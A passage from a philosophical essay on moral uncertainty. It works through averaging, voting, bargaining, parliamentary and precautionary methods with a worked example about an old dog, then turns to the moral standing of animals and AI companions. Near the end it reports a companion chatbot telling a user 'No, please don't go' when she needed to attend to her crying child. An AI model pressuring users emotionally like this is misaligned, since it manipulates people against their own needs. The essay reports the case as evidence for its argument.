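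MacAskill and colleagues know that their method can behave like this. They could avoid it by calculating the spread over every conceivable option, but nobody could do that. They tentatively prefer to use only the options at hand, and admit that a reasonable person might disagree. They also doubt that such reversals expose anyone to losing money through a series of bad trades. But someone who recalculates the spread for every choice can't rely on Gustafsson's finding that averaging passes his test, in which a person plans ahead for what she might learn. That finding applies if she keeps the same exchange rate throughout, and recalculating the spread changes the rate.

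Another problem is that the spread depends on how she counts the options. If the shelter has two branches that do equally good work, listing them as two options instead of one would change the spread. MacAskill and colleagues solve this by giving options sizes, so that the two branches together have the same size as the single option they replaced. This works for obvious duplicates, but it is less clear how large "nothing" should be compared with "cheaper treatment and a smaller gift".

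They recommend equal variance only for theories that can't be compared, and they reject it as an account of how comparable theories compare. Two forms of utilitarianism might agree about human welfare, while only the second also counts animals. A world full of animals contains far more value on the second theory. Equalising the variance would scale down every value on that theory, so a human life would count for less merely because animals counted too. If the woman accepts that her promise gives the two views a common scale, she should use that scale without equalising their variance.

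### Whether relational views supply numbers

All these methods assume that the relational view has scores. For scores to be meaningful, a theory must determine how much better one option is than another, as well as which is better. MacAskill and colleagues explain such differences through gambles. On the relational view, the full treatment scores 9, the shelter 1 and dividing the money 7. Since 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 1 = 7, dividing the money should be as good as a lottery with a 75% chance of the full treatment and a 25% chance that everything goes to the shelter.

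A utilitarian can readily answer questions like that. Someone who thinks in terms of loyalty might refuse, and say that an owner who would let a lottery decide whether her companion gets treatment has already failed it. Other relational views are hard to score for different reasons. Warren's principles limit one another instead of adding up, and Gunkel and Coeckelbergh focus on how people respond to a being, which doesn't obviously produce a quantity. Metz recognises degrees of standing, but ranking persons above dogs doesn't settle how many points a course of treatment deserves.

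If the relational view can only rank the options, the woman needs a method that uses rankings alone. The problem is worse if the view implies that some options can't be compared at all. Suppose she gives a credence of 0.1, a quarter of her credence in the relational view, to a version on which loyalty to one dog can't be compared with the relief of many. The formula then has no figure to multiply by 0.1, so it gives no total for either option. MacAskill and colleagues call this "infectious incomparability", because even a small credence in such a theory could leave almost every option without a total. She could leave that version out and average the rest, but then she would be treating a view she finds credible as certainly false because it is awkward to use.

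She may be able to infer a rough figure from the choices people make. Even a devoted owner will usually pay for painkillers but refuse to sell her house for an operation that might add a week to her dog's life. Such choices show that the owner weighs loyalty against other things, although she may dislike describing it that way. They can't show whether the treatment scores 9 or 8.5, but a rough figure may be enough here because dividing the money ranks first across a wide range of exchange rates. However, if a view forbids weighing on principle, even a rough figure is a mistake by its standards, and anyone who supplies one for it is no longer giving weight to that view.

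### Domination by extreme claims

Averaging takes account of how much is at stake under each theory, so an unlikely theory can determine the result if the stakes it assigns are high enough. Suppose the woman has a credence of 0.01 in a third view, on which failing to do all she can for an old companion is an unforgivable betrayal. On this view the full treatment is worth 1,000 and everything else 0, which adds 10 points to the treatment's total. Her other credences shrink to 0.594 and 0.396 to make room. The treatment now scores about 16.5 and dividing the money about 6.9. Without the extra 10 points, dividing the money would score higher, so the result depends on a view she is 99 per cent sure is false.

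An absolute prohibition can have an even stronger effect. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Doug, who could save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is almost certain he should lie, but he has a tiny credence in a theory on which lying is never permissible. If that theory makes a lie infinitely bad, the expected choiceworthiness of lying is infinitely low, however small his credence. They call this the problem of "fanaticism".

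One reply is to question the figure of 1,000. A theory on which betrayal is gravely wrong need not imply that it is a hundred times as important as keeping a promise. The woman should therefore spread her credence over milder and more extreme versions of the view, and the extreme ones may deserve very little. With a credence of 0.0001, the version that scores 1,000 would add only 0.1, too little to overturn her original result. This correction is sensible if she has independent reasons to find the extreme versions less plausible, but not if she lowers her credence only because she dislikes the outcome. The correction also fails for infinite claims, which outweigh everything else at any credence above zero.

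She might also notice that extreme claims can favor opposite options. If she has the same credence in a view that gives 1,000 to the shelter, the treatment's lead over the shelter shrinks from about 11.4 points to about 1.4. Both would still beat dividing the money, but the choice between them would depend on very small differences in credence. A difference of 0.001 would move the result by a whole point, and hardly anyone knows her own credences that precisely.

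MacAskill and colleagues compare the related worry that one theory will swamp another to a case of factual risk. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and destroy the planet. Until physicists had done the calculations, that possibility would have dominated any estimate of whether the test was worthwhile. Its influence on the estimate would not have been a reason to think the end of the world less bad. In their view, a moral theory with high stakes should likewise have more weight. They agree that it is troubling if a tiny probability of something enormous can dictate a choice, but they regard this as a problem for decision theory in general.

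Teller's case shows that the problem isn't unique to moral doubt, but doesn't solve it. Scientists could check Teller's suggestion with calculations that could bring its probability close to zero. But the woman has no comparable way to test the claim that she would be committing an unforgivable betrayal, so she may always have a small credence in it.

Equalising the spread would remove the problem in the old dog case. If her options were the treatment, the shelter and dividing the money, the third view would add only about 0.014 to the treatment's total, whether it had assigned 1,000 points or a million. But the method would discount a justified warning in the same way, and MacAskill and colleagues don't recommend it for theories that can be compared.

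### Why the quick arguments fail

The calculation for Harry's dinner seems to show that nearly everyone should be vegetarian, including people who doubt that animals matter. Several philosophers have applied the same reasoning to abortion. Suppose Isobel is twenty weeks pregnant and thinks the fetus probably doesn't have a right to life. If it does, an abortion would be a very grave wrong, and if it doesn't, giving the child up for adoption would mean bearing the costs of pregnancy, childbirth and separation for no moral reason. Unless she is extremely confident that it doesn't, the possible wrong seems to outweigh those costs. Lockhart concluded that much of what philosophers have written about the morality of abortion is unnecessary for practical purposes.

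MacAskill and colleagues warn against drawing such conclusions so quickly. The reasoning applies to far more than meat and abortion, and the answers to different moral questions interact. Isobel's choice also depends on whether a right to life includes a right to use another person's body. If she has a credence of 0.1 that the fetus has a right to life, and of 0.5 that such a right would include the use of her body, her credence that abortion would violate it is only 0.05. Harry may also have to consider whether it is good to create animals whose lives are worth living, since farmers would breed fewer animals if people stopped eating meat. This could count in favour of some kinds of farming but would count heavily against others.

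People can also reasonably disagree about how the theories compare, which changes the result again. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with Singer's argument about poverty, and estimate that giving $3,200 to a malaria charity would save a child's life. They think someone in a rich country ought to spend that much to prevent a one in ten chance of a child drowning in front of her. If so, at least ten times as much is at stake if Singer is right as if he is wrong, and a credence of 0.1 in his view is enough to make giving the better choice. They are less sure that she ought to spend it to prevent a one in a hundred chance, so a person whose credence is below 0.01 might reasonably keep the money.

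The woman's table lists only ways of helping dogs. If she has a credence of 0.1 in Singer's view, and he is right that a distant child has a very strong claim on her money, a malaria charity could score higher than any option in the table.

MacAskill and colleagues point out that many plausible theories give extra weight to a person's family and friends, while almost none gives extra weight to strangers. Someone who can do equal good for a friend or a stranger should therefore help the friend, even if she is fairly confident that everyone's welfare matters equally. Suppose the woman could buy only one course of treatment, and it would do equal good for her old dog or a stray. The same reasoning would favour her own dog, because the relational view gives her a reason to choose it and the interest-based view gives her no reason to prefer either.

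## Bargaining and voting between frameworks

Averaging requires scores from every theory and an exchange rate between them. A person who has no exchange rate, or whose theories only rank the options, can instead treat the theories like parties in an election or a negotiation, and give each one influence in proportion to her credence in it. The woman with the old dog would give the interest-based view 60 per cent of the influence and the relational view 40 per cent.

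### Voting with rankings

MacAskill and colleagues think Kant's ethics probably only ranks options. Kant holds that murder is worse than lying and that lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but they doubt it makes sense to ask which gap is larger. For theories like this they recommend the Borda count, a voting method that gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. For each option, a person multiplies the points from each theory by her credence in that theory and adds the results.

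Both views rank doing nothing last, so the woman can leave it out without changing the order of the rest.

| Option | Interest-based view (0.6) | Relational view (0.4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sum to the shelter | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Cheaper treatment and a smaller gift | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Full treatment for the old dog | 0 | 2 | 0.8 |

The shelter wins, as it did under My Favourite Theory. When two theories rank the options in exactly opposite orders, the Borda count always selects the option that the more probable theory ranks first. If she were evenly divided between the two views, all three options would tie at 1 point each, although many people would prefer the compromise. MacAskill and colleagues accept the tie because they see no reason to be more cautious with rankings than with averages.

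The method is more useful with three theories. In one of their examples, a judge named Julia can convict an innocent man to prevent a riot, order a retrial or acquit him. Her credences are:

- 0.35 in a utilitarian theory that ranks conviction first, then a retrial, then acquittal.
- 0.34 in common-sense morality, which ranks a retrial first, then acquittal, then conviction.
- 0.31 in a theory of strict duties, which ranks acquittal first, then a retrial, then conviction.

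My Favourite Theory implies that she should convict him. Under the Borda count, the retrial gets 1.34 points, acquittal 0.96 and conviction 0.70. Ranking the retrial first seems right, since every theory ranks it at least second.

Voting theorists often prefer methods that select any option that would beat every rival head-to-head. The retrial would also win under these methods. But MacAskill and colleagues reject all such methods because, unlike with the Borda count, becoming more confident in a theory can lead to a result that the theory ranks lower.

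The Borda count ignores how large the gaps between options are. Choosing the shelter over dividing the money gains 1 point on one view and loses 6 on the other, yet the count treats both gaps as a single step. That may be unavoidable if the relational view only ranks options, but it wastes information if the view also scores them.

Adding an option can also change the winner, even if both views rank it below another option. Suppose the woman could buy the old dog a new bed and keep the rest of her money. The interest-based view ranks this below the other three options, and the relational view ranks it between dividing the money and the shelter. Dividing the money now wins with 2.0 points, while the shelter and the full treatment get 1.8 each.

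### Bargaining from a fallback

In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (2019), Greaves and Cotton-Barratt adapt a method that the mathematician John Nash devised for bargaining between people. Imagine a negotiator for each view, whose only aim is the best result by that view's standard. The method then has four steps:

1. Choose a fallback, which is what happens if the negotiators don't agree.
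2. Rule out any option that is worse than the fallback on either view.
3. Work out how much each remaining option gains over the fallback on each view.
4. Raise each gain to the power of the credence in that view, multiply the results, and choose the option with the highest product.

If d₁ and d₂ are the fallback's scores on the two views, the product for option A is:

(V₁(A) − d₁)^p₁ × (V₂(A) − d₂)^p₂

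Suppose the fallback is a lottery that picks which view to follow, with each view's probability equal to her credence in it. The shelter then has a 0.6 chance of getting everything, and the old dog has a 0.4 chance of getting the full treatment. The lottery is worth 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5, or 6.8, on the interest-based view, and 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 9, or 4.2, on the relational view. The full treatment is worse than the lottery on the interest-based view, where it scores 5, and giving everything to the shelter is worse on the relational view, where it scores 1. Dividing the money scores 7 on each view and is the only one of her options that beats the lottery on both.

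The woman doesn't need an exchange rate for this, because multiplying every relational score by ten would increase every product by the same factor and leave the order unchanged. Splitting a view into identical versions also makes no difference, because their powers add up to the original credence.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also count lotteries as options, which changes the result. Dividing the money gains only 0.2 on the interest-based view and 2.8 on the relational view, for a product of about 0.57. An 80 per cent chance of dividing it and a 20 per cent chance of giving it all to the shelter would gain 0.4 and 1.6, for a product of about 0.70, the highest available. If she applies the method strictly, she should therefore choose this lottery.

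Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see this preference for gambling as a weakness. They imagine a donor, James, who can't decide between charities for poor people and for animals. If, on each theory, every pound given to a charity does the same amount of good, their method treats splitting the money as no better than tossing a suitably weighted coin to decide which charity gets all of it. They doubt that people who want to split a donation would be just as happy to toss a coin.

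The choice of fallback is a more basic problem. When a union negotiates with an employer, the fallback may be a strike, and both sides can estimate its cost. Imaginary negotiators have no equivalent of a strike. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several fallbacks and find none clearly correct. The table shows the results under some of these and under two others that arise from ordinary circumstances.

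| Fallback | Worth on the interest-based view | Worth on the relational view | Best of her options | Best if lotteries count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each view decides with a probability equal to its credence | 6.8 | 4.2 | Dividing | 80% chance of dividing, 20% of the shelter |
| She does nothing | 0 | 0 | Dividing | Dividing |
| Each view gets its worst score among the other three options | 5 | 1 | Dividing | Dividing |
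| A standing order sends everything to the shelter | 8 | 1 | Shelter | Shelter |
| The vet has already booked the full treatment | 5 | 9 | Full treatment | Full treatment |

Dividing the money does well under the first three fallbacks. But if the fallback is a standing order she has set up to the shelter, no other option is as good on the interest-based view, so the imaginary negotiator for that view has no reason to compromise. She could cancel the order in a minute, so it seems a poor basis for deciding what she owes her dog.

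The fallback also determines how much her credences matter. If the fallback is the lottery and her credence in the interest-based view rises above two thirds, the lottery is worth more than 7 on that view, and dividing the money is no longer better. If the fallback is doing nothing, dividing the money remains her best option until that credence reaches about 0.94.

### Dividing the money in proportion

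Large donors already split their giving between causes partly because they are unsure which moral outlook is correct. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) defend a version of this practice in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*. In their main example, Jane is giving away her fortune and can't decide between deworming pills for distant children and soup kitchens near her home. They think she should give each cause a share equal to her credence in the theory that favours it.

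Averaging rarely gives this result. Suppose Jane has a credence of 0.6 in a theory on which a dollar does five times as much good when spent on deworming, and 0.4 in a theory on which it does five times as much when spent on soup kitchens. Every dollar she moves to deworming raises the average, so she should move them all.

Kaczmarek and colleagues call their proposal the Moral Marketplace Theory. Each view's negotiator owns a share of the money and may spend it freely or trade with the others. If the woman has £1,000, £600 goes to the shelter and £400 to the old dog. This split is the compromise in her table if the cheaper treatment costs £400.

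If the cheaper treatment costs £700, her £400 may buy only painkillers. Suppose painkillers and a £600 gift score 6 on the interest-based view and 3 on the relational view. Both negotiators would prefer to pay for the treatment and give the remaining £300 to the shelter, because that combination scores 7 on each view. The proportional split is therefore a fallback that they can improve on by agreement. Kaczmarek and colleagues use Nash's formula to choose between possible deals, but they omit the powers because the shares already reflect her credences.

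Trade matters most when the two sides would otherwise cancel each other out. In another example, Jane is evenly divided between a theory on which it is good to create happy people and one on which it is gravely wrong to create anyone. If she splits her savings between a fertility charity and a contraception charity, she achieves nothing on either theory. Mosquito nets do some good on both theories, so both negotiators would agree to spend everything on nets.

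Many choices involve nothing divisible. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a runaway trolley that will kill two strangers unless you push a man named George in front of it. You have a credence of 0.1 in a theory on which you should push him and 0.9 in one on which pushing him would violate his rights. You can't half push him, and even dangling his legs over the track would violate his rights.

For such cases they suggest giving each negotiator a lottery ticket, with a chance of winning equal to the credence in the view that negotiator represents. The negotiators can make deals before the draw. If they can't agree, George has a 10 per cent chance of being pushed, which one of the three philosophers finds plausible and another finds "wildly unattractive". They also offer a version without the draw, in which you do whatever would have been most likely to win. This spares George, but when no deal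 is possible it amounts to choosing the option most likely to be right, which again ignores how much is at stake.

Negotiators for two views can still benefit from making a deal before a lottery decides between them. Suppose ten giraffes and twenty canaries are trapped in separate flooding mineshafts. You can save one whole group and lose the other, or you can leave the shafts alone, in which case six giraffes and twelve canaries survive. You are evenly divided between Peter Singer's view, on which every animal counts equally here, and Shelly Kagan's, on which a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe. Singer's view favors saving the canaries, and Kagan's favors saving the giraffes. A coin toss between the two rescues has an expected value of 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Leaving the shafts alone is worth 18 and 9 by a simple count (Kaczmarek and colleagues give 16 and 8),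 so both negotiators would agree to it.

The outcome of bargaining also depends on how a person groups her decisions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is evenly divided between a utilitarian theory, on which the donation matters far more, and common-sense morality, on which the killing matters far more. If she takes the decisions separately, the bargaining solution is to toss a coin for each. If she takes them together, each theory's negotiator gives way on the decision that matters less under that theory, so she lets two die and gives the money to reducing the risk of extinction.

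Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a person should consider together all the decisions she can make now. Jenny can easily make both decisions at once, so she should. This seems sensible, but it means a slightly better planner with the same moral beliefs might have to act differently. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in 2019 that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of averaging. They say only that it is neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior in the 2024 version of their article, which Kaczmarek and colleagues quote.

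### A parliament of theories

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that a morally uncertain person could imagine a parliament. Newberry and Ord develop the idea in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021). Each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates negotiate, propose compromises and trade votes, and then each votes for one option.

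Under ordinary majority rule, the woman's 60 interest-based delegates could send everything to the shelter without bargaining with the other 40. Newberry and Ord therefore have the delegates negotiate believing that a lottery will decide the result, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. This is the same lottery as before, worth 6.8 on one view and 4.2 on the other, so both groups would do better by voting to divide the money. In fact, no lottery takes place, and the option with the most votes wins. If the interest-based delegates knew this, they would have no reason to compromise. Newberry and Ord think the deception is harmless because the delegates are imaginary.

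Their main example concerns a diner, Kira, who can order pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry. In her parliament of 100:

- 40 delegates think only human welfare matters, and prefer the pie.
- 30 also count pigs but not clams, and prefer the linguine.
- 10 count all animals, and prefer the curry.
- 20 think eating pork is always wrong, and would accept either of the other dishes.

My Favourite Theory selects the pie, and the linguine is the option most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it. Their guess is reasonable, but they don't calculate the outcome, and someone else might predict a different deal.

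They also argue that a parliament can find compromises that averaging never would. Suppose dividing the woman's money scored only 6 on both views. No credences or exchange rate would then make it the best option on average, and her delegates wouldn't choose it under the imagined lottery either. The interest-based delegates would accept it only if they held at most a third of the seats, and the relational delegates only if the interest-based delegates held at least three eighths, which can't both be true. So if the delegates judge lotteries by their average score, the voting rule that Newberry and Ord prefer doesn't produce the advantage they claim for it.

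Newberry and Ord acknowledge that a parliament, like My Favourite Option, can make circular choices when it considers options in pairs. Settling many decisions together would reduce the problem, but few people can plan that far ahead. Newberry and Ord also admit that political theorists disagree about how a real parliament should work.

### Requirements and small minorities

The methods differ in what a person has to know and in how much power a very unlikely view can have.

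| Method | What it requires | Power of a view with a credence of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | A ranking from each theory and a settled list of options | Can decide only a close result |
| Nash bargaining | Scores that reflect each theory's attitude to gambles, and a fallback | Can block any option it rates below the fallback |
| Proportional division | Something divisible, plus scores if the views are to trade | Controls 1 per cent of the resources |
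| Moral parliament | A prediction of how the delegates would bargain | Has one vote in 100, which it can trade |

A third view scores the full treatment at 1,000 and everything else at 0. When the woman averaged, this view determined the result, even though her credence in it was only 0.01. Under the Borda count, it barely changes the totals, and the shelter still wins. Under proportional division, it determines how £10 is spent.

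Kaczmarek and colleagues expect bargaining to guard against such views, because multiplying a theory's scores by a large number gives it no extra influence. But under Nash's method, the third view, which she is 99 per cent sure is false, still blocks dividing the money, the only compromise that scores better than the fallback lottery on both main views. With the third view included, the lottery gives the old dog a chance of about 41 per cent of getting the full treatment. On that view, the lottery therefore scores 406 and dividing the money scores 0, which rules out dividing. The two main views still rule out the shelter and the full treatment, so she has no options left.

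The result is no better if the fallback is doing nothing. Dividing the money then gains nothing on the third view, so its product is zero and the full treatment wins. Allowing lotteries reduces this to roughly a 15 per cent chance of the full treatment, which is still a lot for a credence of 0.01. The parliament avoids this problem because it doesn't need unanimity, so the other 99 delegates can agree to divide the money and outvote the last one.

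Greaves and Cotton-Barratt identify another way for an unlikely theory to win. If the fallback is terrible according to the likely theory but only slightly bad according to the unlikely one, the likely theory's negotiator has to accept poor terms to get a deal. The same thing happens when people bargain, but it gives the woman no reason to think better of the unlikely theory.

### Theories that refuse to compromise

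A compromise can sometimes fully satisfy an absolute view. Kira's 20 delegates who oppose all pork get everything they want from the lentil curry. Similarly, dividing the money could satisfy a relational view that forbids leaving an old companion in pain, provided the cheaper treatment relieves the pain.

If the relational view instead requires the woman to do everything she can for her dog, the cheaper treatment is still a betrayal, and no less of one because the view was given 40 per cent of the influence. The theory that George has a right not to be pushed has the same difficulty with a lottery. Its supporters would probably think that drawing lots for his life already fails to respect him.

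Nash's method can't easily represent a theory that refuses to trade a being's standing against anything else. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assume that every theory weighs risks by the standard rules of expected utility, and they admit that this is awkward because some theories don't. A theory that refuses all such trades needs a negotiator who never makes a deal, and that negotiator will either block every agreement or have no influence on one.

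Delegates have more room to bargain when the parliament settles several matters together. The relational delegates could give way on all the woman's other donations in return for the full treatment, which they regard as essential. This works only if she has other decisions to trade and the interest-based delegates think the exchange worthwhile.

Proportional division raises a further worry when the question is whether a being has any moral standing. Suppose a doctor has a credence of 0.4 that a permanently unconscious patient has full moral standing and 0.6 that she has none. Giving her 40 per cent of the care due to a conscious patient would be too little if she has full standing and too much if she has none. That share would suit someone with two fifths of a person's standing, which the doctor is certain this patient doesn't have.

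That doesn't prove the compromise is a mistake, since the same was true when Susan split her drug between Anne and the chimpanzee. But her choice was sensible because splitting the drug was nearly as good as the best option on each theory. Half a dose was enough to save each patient, whereas 40 per cent of intensive care might save nobody.

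## Protecting a being when any credible ground supports it

The doctor could give the unconscious patient full protection because one theory she takes seriously supports it, instead of scaling her care to fit her doubts. She would then be following an inclusive rule. If a person finds a ground of moral standing credible, and a being may well satisfy it, she should give the being the protection that ground supports, even if she thinks another ground is more likely to be correct.

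Anyone who adopts the rule has to decide how likely a ground must be to count as credible. Suppose the doctor sets the threshold at 0.05. Her credence that the patient has full standing is 0.4, which is above the threshold, so she provides full care, as she would if it were 0.1 or 0.9. She also has to decide what protection means, since it could be anything from thinking about the patient before acting to treating the patient as if she certainly had standing.

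### Paying more than a risk is worth

Many choices that people call cautious are just good bets. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong 2026) distinguishes precaution from ordinary expected-value reasoning. Giving up 1 unit to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000 is a good bet, because the expected loss is 10. Giving up 10 units to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing 500 is a bad bet, because the expected loss is 5. A person follows a distinctively precautionary principle only if she will sometimes take the second bet, accepting a worse average outcome to avoid the worst one. Such a principle may also help when nobody can quantify the risk.

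*The Moral Problem of Other Minds* (Sebo 2018) draws a similar contrast for beings that might be sentient. Suppose a crab has a 0.5 chance of feeling pain. An expected value principle gives its possible pain half the weight of certain pain. A precautionary principle gives it full weight, and an "incautionary" principle allows people to ignore it. Sebo finds the first two more plausible than the third. His later book, *The Moral Circle*, leaves open the choice between "expected weight" and precaution, though Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong note that its chapter titles, such as "If You Might Matter, We Should Assume You Do", lean towards precaution.

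The inclusive rule doesn't tell the woman with the old dog how to divide her money, because every dog she could spend it on has moral standing on at least one view she finds credible. She could instead apply the same caution to her options by working out how far each one falls short of the best option on each view, then choosing the one whose largest shortfall is smallest.

| Option | Shortfall on the interest-based view | Shortfall on the relational view | Larger shortfall |
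|---|---|---|---|
| Full treatment for the old dog | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Whole sum to the shelter | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Cheaper treatment and a smaller gift | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Nothing | 8 | 9 | 9 |

She should divide the money, as she should if she averages. But the two methods can lead to different choices. If her credence in the relational view were only 0.1, the shelter would average 7.3 points and dividing the money would average 7, yet the cautious choice would still be to divide it. She would give up 0.3 points on average to avoid a one in ten chance of falling 8 points short.

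This method still requires a point to mean the same on both views, and its result depends heavily on the threshold. The view that anything less than full treatment is an unforgivable betrayal would decide the matter if the threshold were below 0.01, but she would ignore it completely if the threshold were above 0.01.

### Precautions for doubtful sentience

Philosophers have developed precautionary rules mainly for doubt about sentience. *The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2024) opens with the case of Kate Bainbridge, who at 26 had inflammation of the brain and spinal cord that left her unresponsive for about five months. Her doctors assumed she was unconscious, and nobody explained her feeding tube to her. Once she could communicate again, she described how painful and frightening her treatment had been.

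Birch calls a being a "sentience candidate" if it meets two conditions. The evidence must imply a realistic possibility of sentience that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore, and it must be rich enough for them to identify what might harm the being and design precautions. Octopuses, crabs and adult insects qualify. Spiders, snails and insect larvae don't yet, but Birch makes them priorities for investigation. Two principles then connect the evidence to action:

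- People should avoid causing gratuitous suffering to sentient beings, whether deliberately or through recklessness or negligence. Suffering is gratuitous if the activity that causes it is indefensible or if people fail to take proportionate precautions.
- It is reckless or negligent to make decisions that create a risk of suffering for a sentience candidate without considering which precautions would be proportionate.

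Birch would have citizens' panels judge which precautions are proportionate. Birch's principles are weaker than the inclusive rule, since they require people to consider precautions but don't promise full protection. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong can't tell whether Birch wants people to take greater precautions than the expected harm justifies. Bainbridge's case doesn't settle this, because even a small chance of so much suffering would outweigh the drawbacks of sedating her.

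Sebo (2024) is more willing to name a figure. In *The Edge of the Moral Circle*, he compares his book with Birch's and says he would give at least some consideration to any being with a one in a thousand chance of mattering.

### When the doubt is about the ground

Birch bases his framework on a duty that he thinks every reasonable ethical view accepts, the duty to avoid causing gratuitous suffering. A person who is sure that only sentient beings matter can therefore take precautions for crabs without changing her moral theory. But this duty gives her no reason to protect a chatbot that she is sure feels nothing. When the doubt is about why a being matters, people no longer agree on what the precaution is supposed to prevent.

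Birch mostly separates moral doubt about what gives a being standing from factual doubt about whether it is sentient. He holds that the ethics of abortion depends mainly on personhood and bodily autonomy, not on when a fetus becomes sentient. Sebo deliberately considers both kinds of doubt together. He thinks an AI system that pursues goals deserves consideration because agency might be enough for standing and because the system might be sentient. According to Sebo, Birch has expressed doubt about this kind of argument and avoids it in the book, although he has co-authored work that makes a similar one.

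Including doubt about grounds can greatly change the probability that a being has standing. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 0.02 chance that a companion chatbot can feel anything. She has a credence of 0.6 in the interest-based view and 0.4 in a relational view on which the chatbot's bond with its user is enough for standing. Her credence that it has standing is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4, or 0.412, and nearly all of that comes from the relational view. For an identical copy that nobody has ever talked to, her credence is 0.012. Both are above Sebo's threshold of one in a thousand.

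Even someone who thinks a being matters because of its interests can be unsure whether having interests requires feeling. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) mentions an argument by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini that major theories of wellbeing imply that some existing AI systems have wellbeing even if they aren't conscious.

The grounds can also support opposite protections. If the chatbot matters because of its place in a user's life, the company may have to keep it running. If it matters because it can feel, and it is in constant distress, keeping it running could be the worst thing the company could do. When the doubt is about whether a being is sentient, people at least know they are trying to prevent suffering. But a person who follows the inclusive rule may have to choose which ground's protection to provide, and the rule gives her no way to do so.

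Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest extending Birch's first principle to include a duty not to gratuitously violate the principles of any reasonable ethical view. This is close to the inclusive rule, but it sensibly covers only gratuitous violations. A company might violate the duty if it deleted a companion chatbot to save a trivial sum, but probably not if it could no longer afford to run the chatbot.

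The extension would be hard to reconcile with Birch's aim of finding reforms that all reasonable views can accept as fair, because the inclusive rule would let supporters of any one reasonable view insist on a change to the status quo. Sebo reports John Adenitire's worry that Birch's aim has the opposite effect, letting supporters of any reasonable view veto such a change.

### Danaher's argument from unequal risks

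People who favour inclusion usually argue that wrongly excluding a being is much worse than wrongly including it. Danaher sets out the four possible outcomes in *Moral Uncertainty and Our Relationships with Unknown Minds*.

| | People treat it as having standing | People treat it as having none |
|---|---|---|
| It has standing | Rightful inclusion | Wrongful exclusion |
| It has no standing | Wrongful inclusion | Rightful exclusion |

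He then gives an argument in six steps. Applied to a company that could delete a companion chatbot or keep it running, the steps are:

1. The company must choose between deleting and keeping the chatbot, and doesn't know which is morally acceptable.
2. To find out, it would have to know whether the chatbot has standing.
3. If the chatbot has standing, deleting it is clearly wrong and keeping it is acceptable.
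4. If the chatbot has no standing, both options are acceptable, and deleting it has little extra benefit.
5. The company ought to minimise expected moral costs.
6. The company therefore ought to keep the chatbot.

The fifth step is an ordinary expected-value premise, even though it sounds precautionary. Danaher concentrates on uncertainty about the chatbot's mind, but the argument also works for uncertainty about what gives a being moral standing. It depends heavily on the fourth step, the claim that we lose little by wrongly granting a being standing.

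Danaher doubts that claim for artificial beings, at least if their standing would include a right to exist. Time and money spent on a machine that doesn't matter can't be spent on people who do. Some reply that compassion grows with use, as a parent's love does when a second child arrives. Danaher answers that the parent's time is still limited.

Danaher also cites a study by Joshua Rottman and colleagues, who asked about 1,000 Americans to place family, strangers, animals and parts of nature in circles of moral concern. A third put animals and nature ahead of marginalised groups of people. Those who favoured nature and those who favoured humans showed the same total amount of concern. He warns that this is one study with an unrepresentative sample. It also concerned things like parrots and rainforests, and the ranking doesn't show that caring about parrots caused anyone to care less about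 people.

Danaher's other argument is that people can avoid wronging artificial beings by not creating them. He accepts that this may prove impossible but thinks people should try. This is a good reason not to build beings of doubtful standing, but not a reason to disregard one that already exists. It also makes sense only if such beings might matter. Danaher partly recognises this when he says his conclusion is, more properly, against creating them.

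### Friendship without standing

When Danaher applies the same analysis to friendship, he narrowly reaches the opposite conclusion. He focuses mainly on what Aristotle called friendships of virtue, in which each friend cares about the other, so both seem to need minds. Someone who mistakes a machine for such a friend may have less time for human friends, and the company that controls the machine could use it to spy on or manipulate them.

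On the other hand, many lonely people have room for more friends. Danaher cites some evidence that lonely people are the most inclined to see minds in animals and machines, so an artificial friend may not take the place of a human one. If a machine really can be a friend, refusing its friendship would be a serious loss. Danaher finds no decisive difference between the risks, but thinks they slightly favour being open to such friendships.

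He admits that this conflicts with his view of standing, because anyone who builds machines good enough to be friends will probably build some that have standing, or at least some whose standing is in real doubt. He calls for further analysis to weigh the benefits of friendship against the harms of wrongful inclusion. He is unsure how that analysis would turn out, but leans towards putting humans first and helping lonely people find human friends.

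The two conclusions are compatible as choices made under uncertainty. A man who isn't sure whether his chatbot has moral standing could be open to friendship with it while opposing a law that gives it a right to exist, because the two choices would have different consequences if they were mistaken. The two attitudes are harder to combine within the friendship itself. Friends of the kind Danaher describes each care about the other for the other's sake, and someone who cares about a chatbot in that way is already treating it as having moral standing.

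The combination is least stable for someone who takes relational views seriously. If standing depends on having a mind, she can ask about standing and friendship separately. But if a relationship can give a being standing, as Coeckelbergh and Gunkel believe, then befriending the chatbot may give it the standing she doubted, whether or not the friendship is evidence of a mind. Danaher's position therefore suits someone who is fairly confident that relational views are false.

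### The costs of wrongful inclusion

Emilia Kaczmarek (2026), not the Kaczmarek who defends bargaining, argues in *The Moral Status of AI and the Precautionary Principle* that wrongful inclusion of AI is already causing harm. She cites reports of people with delusions of a special relationship with a chatbot, including a man who believed a company had murdered a conscious being inside its software. In a less extreme example, a woman told her Replika companion that she had to stop talking because her child was crying, and it replied, "No, please don't go."

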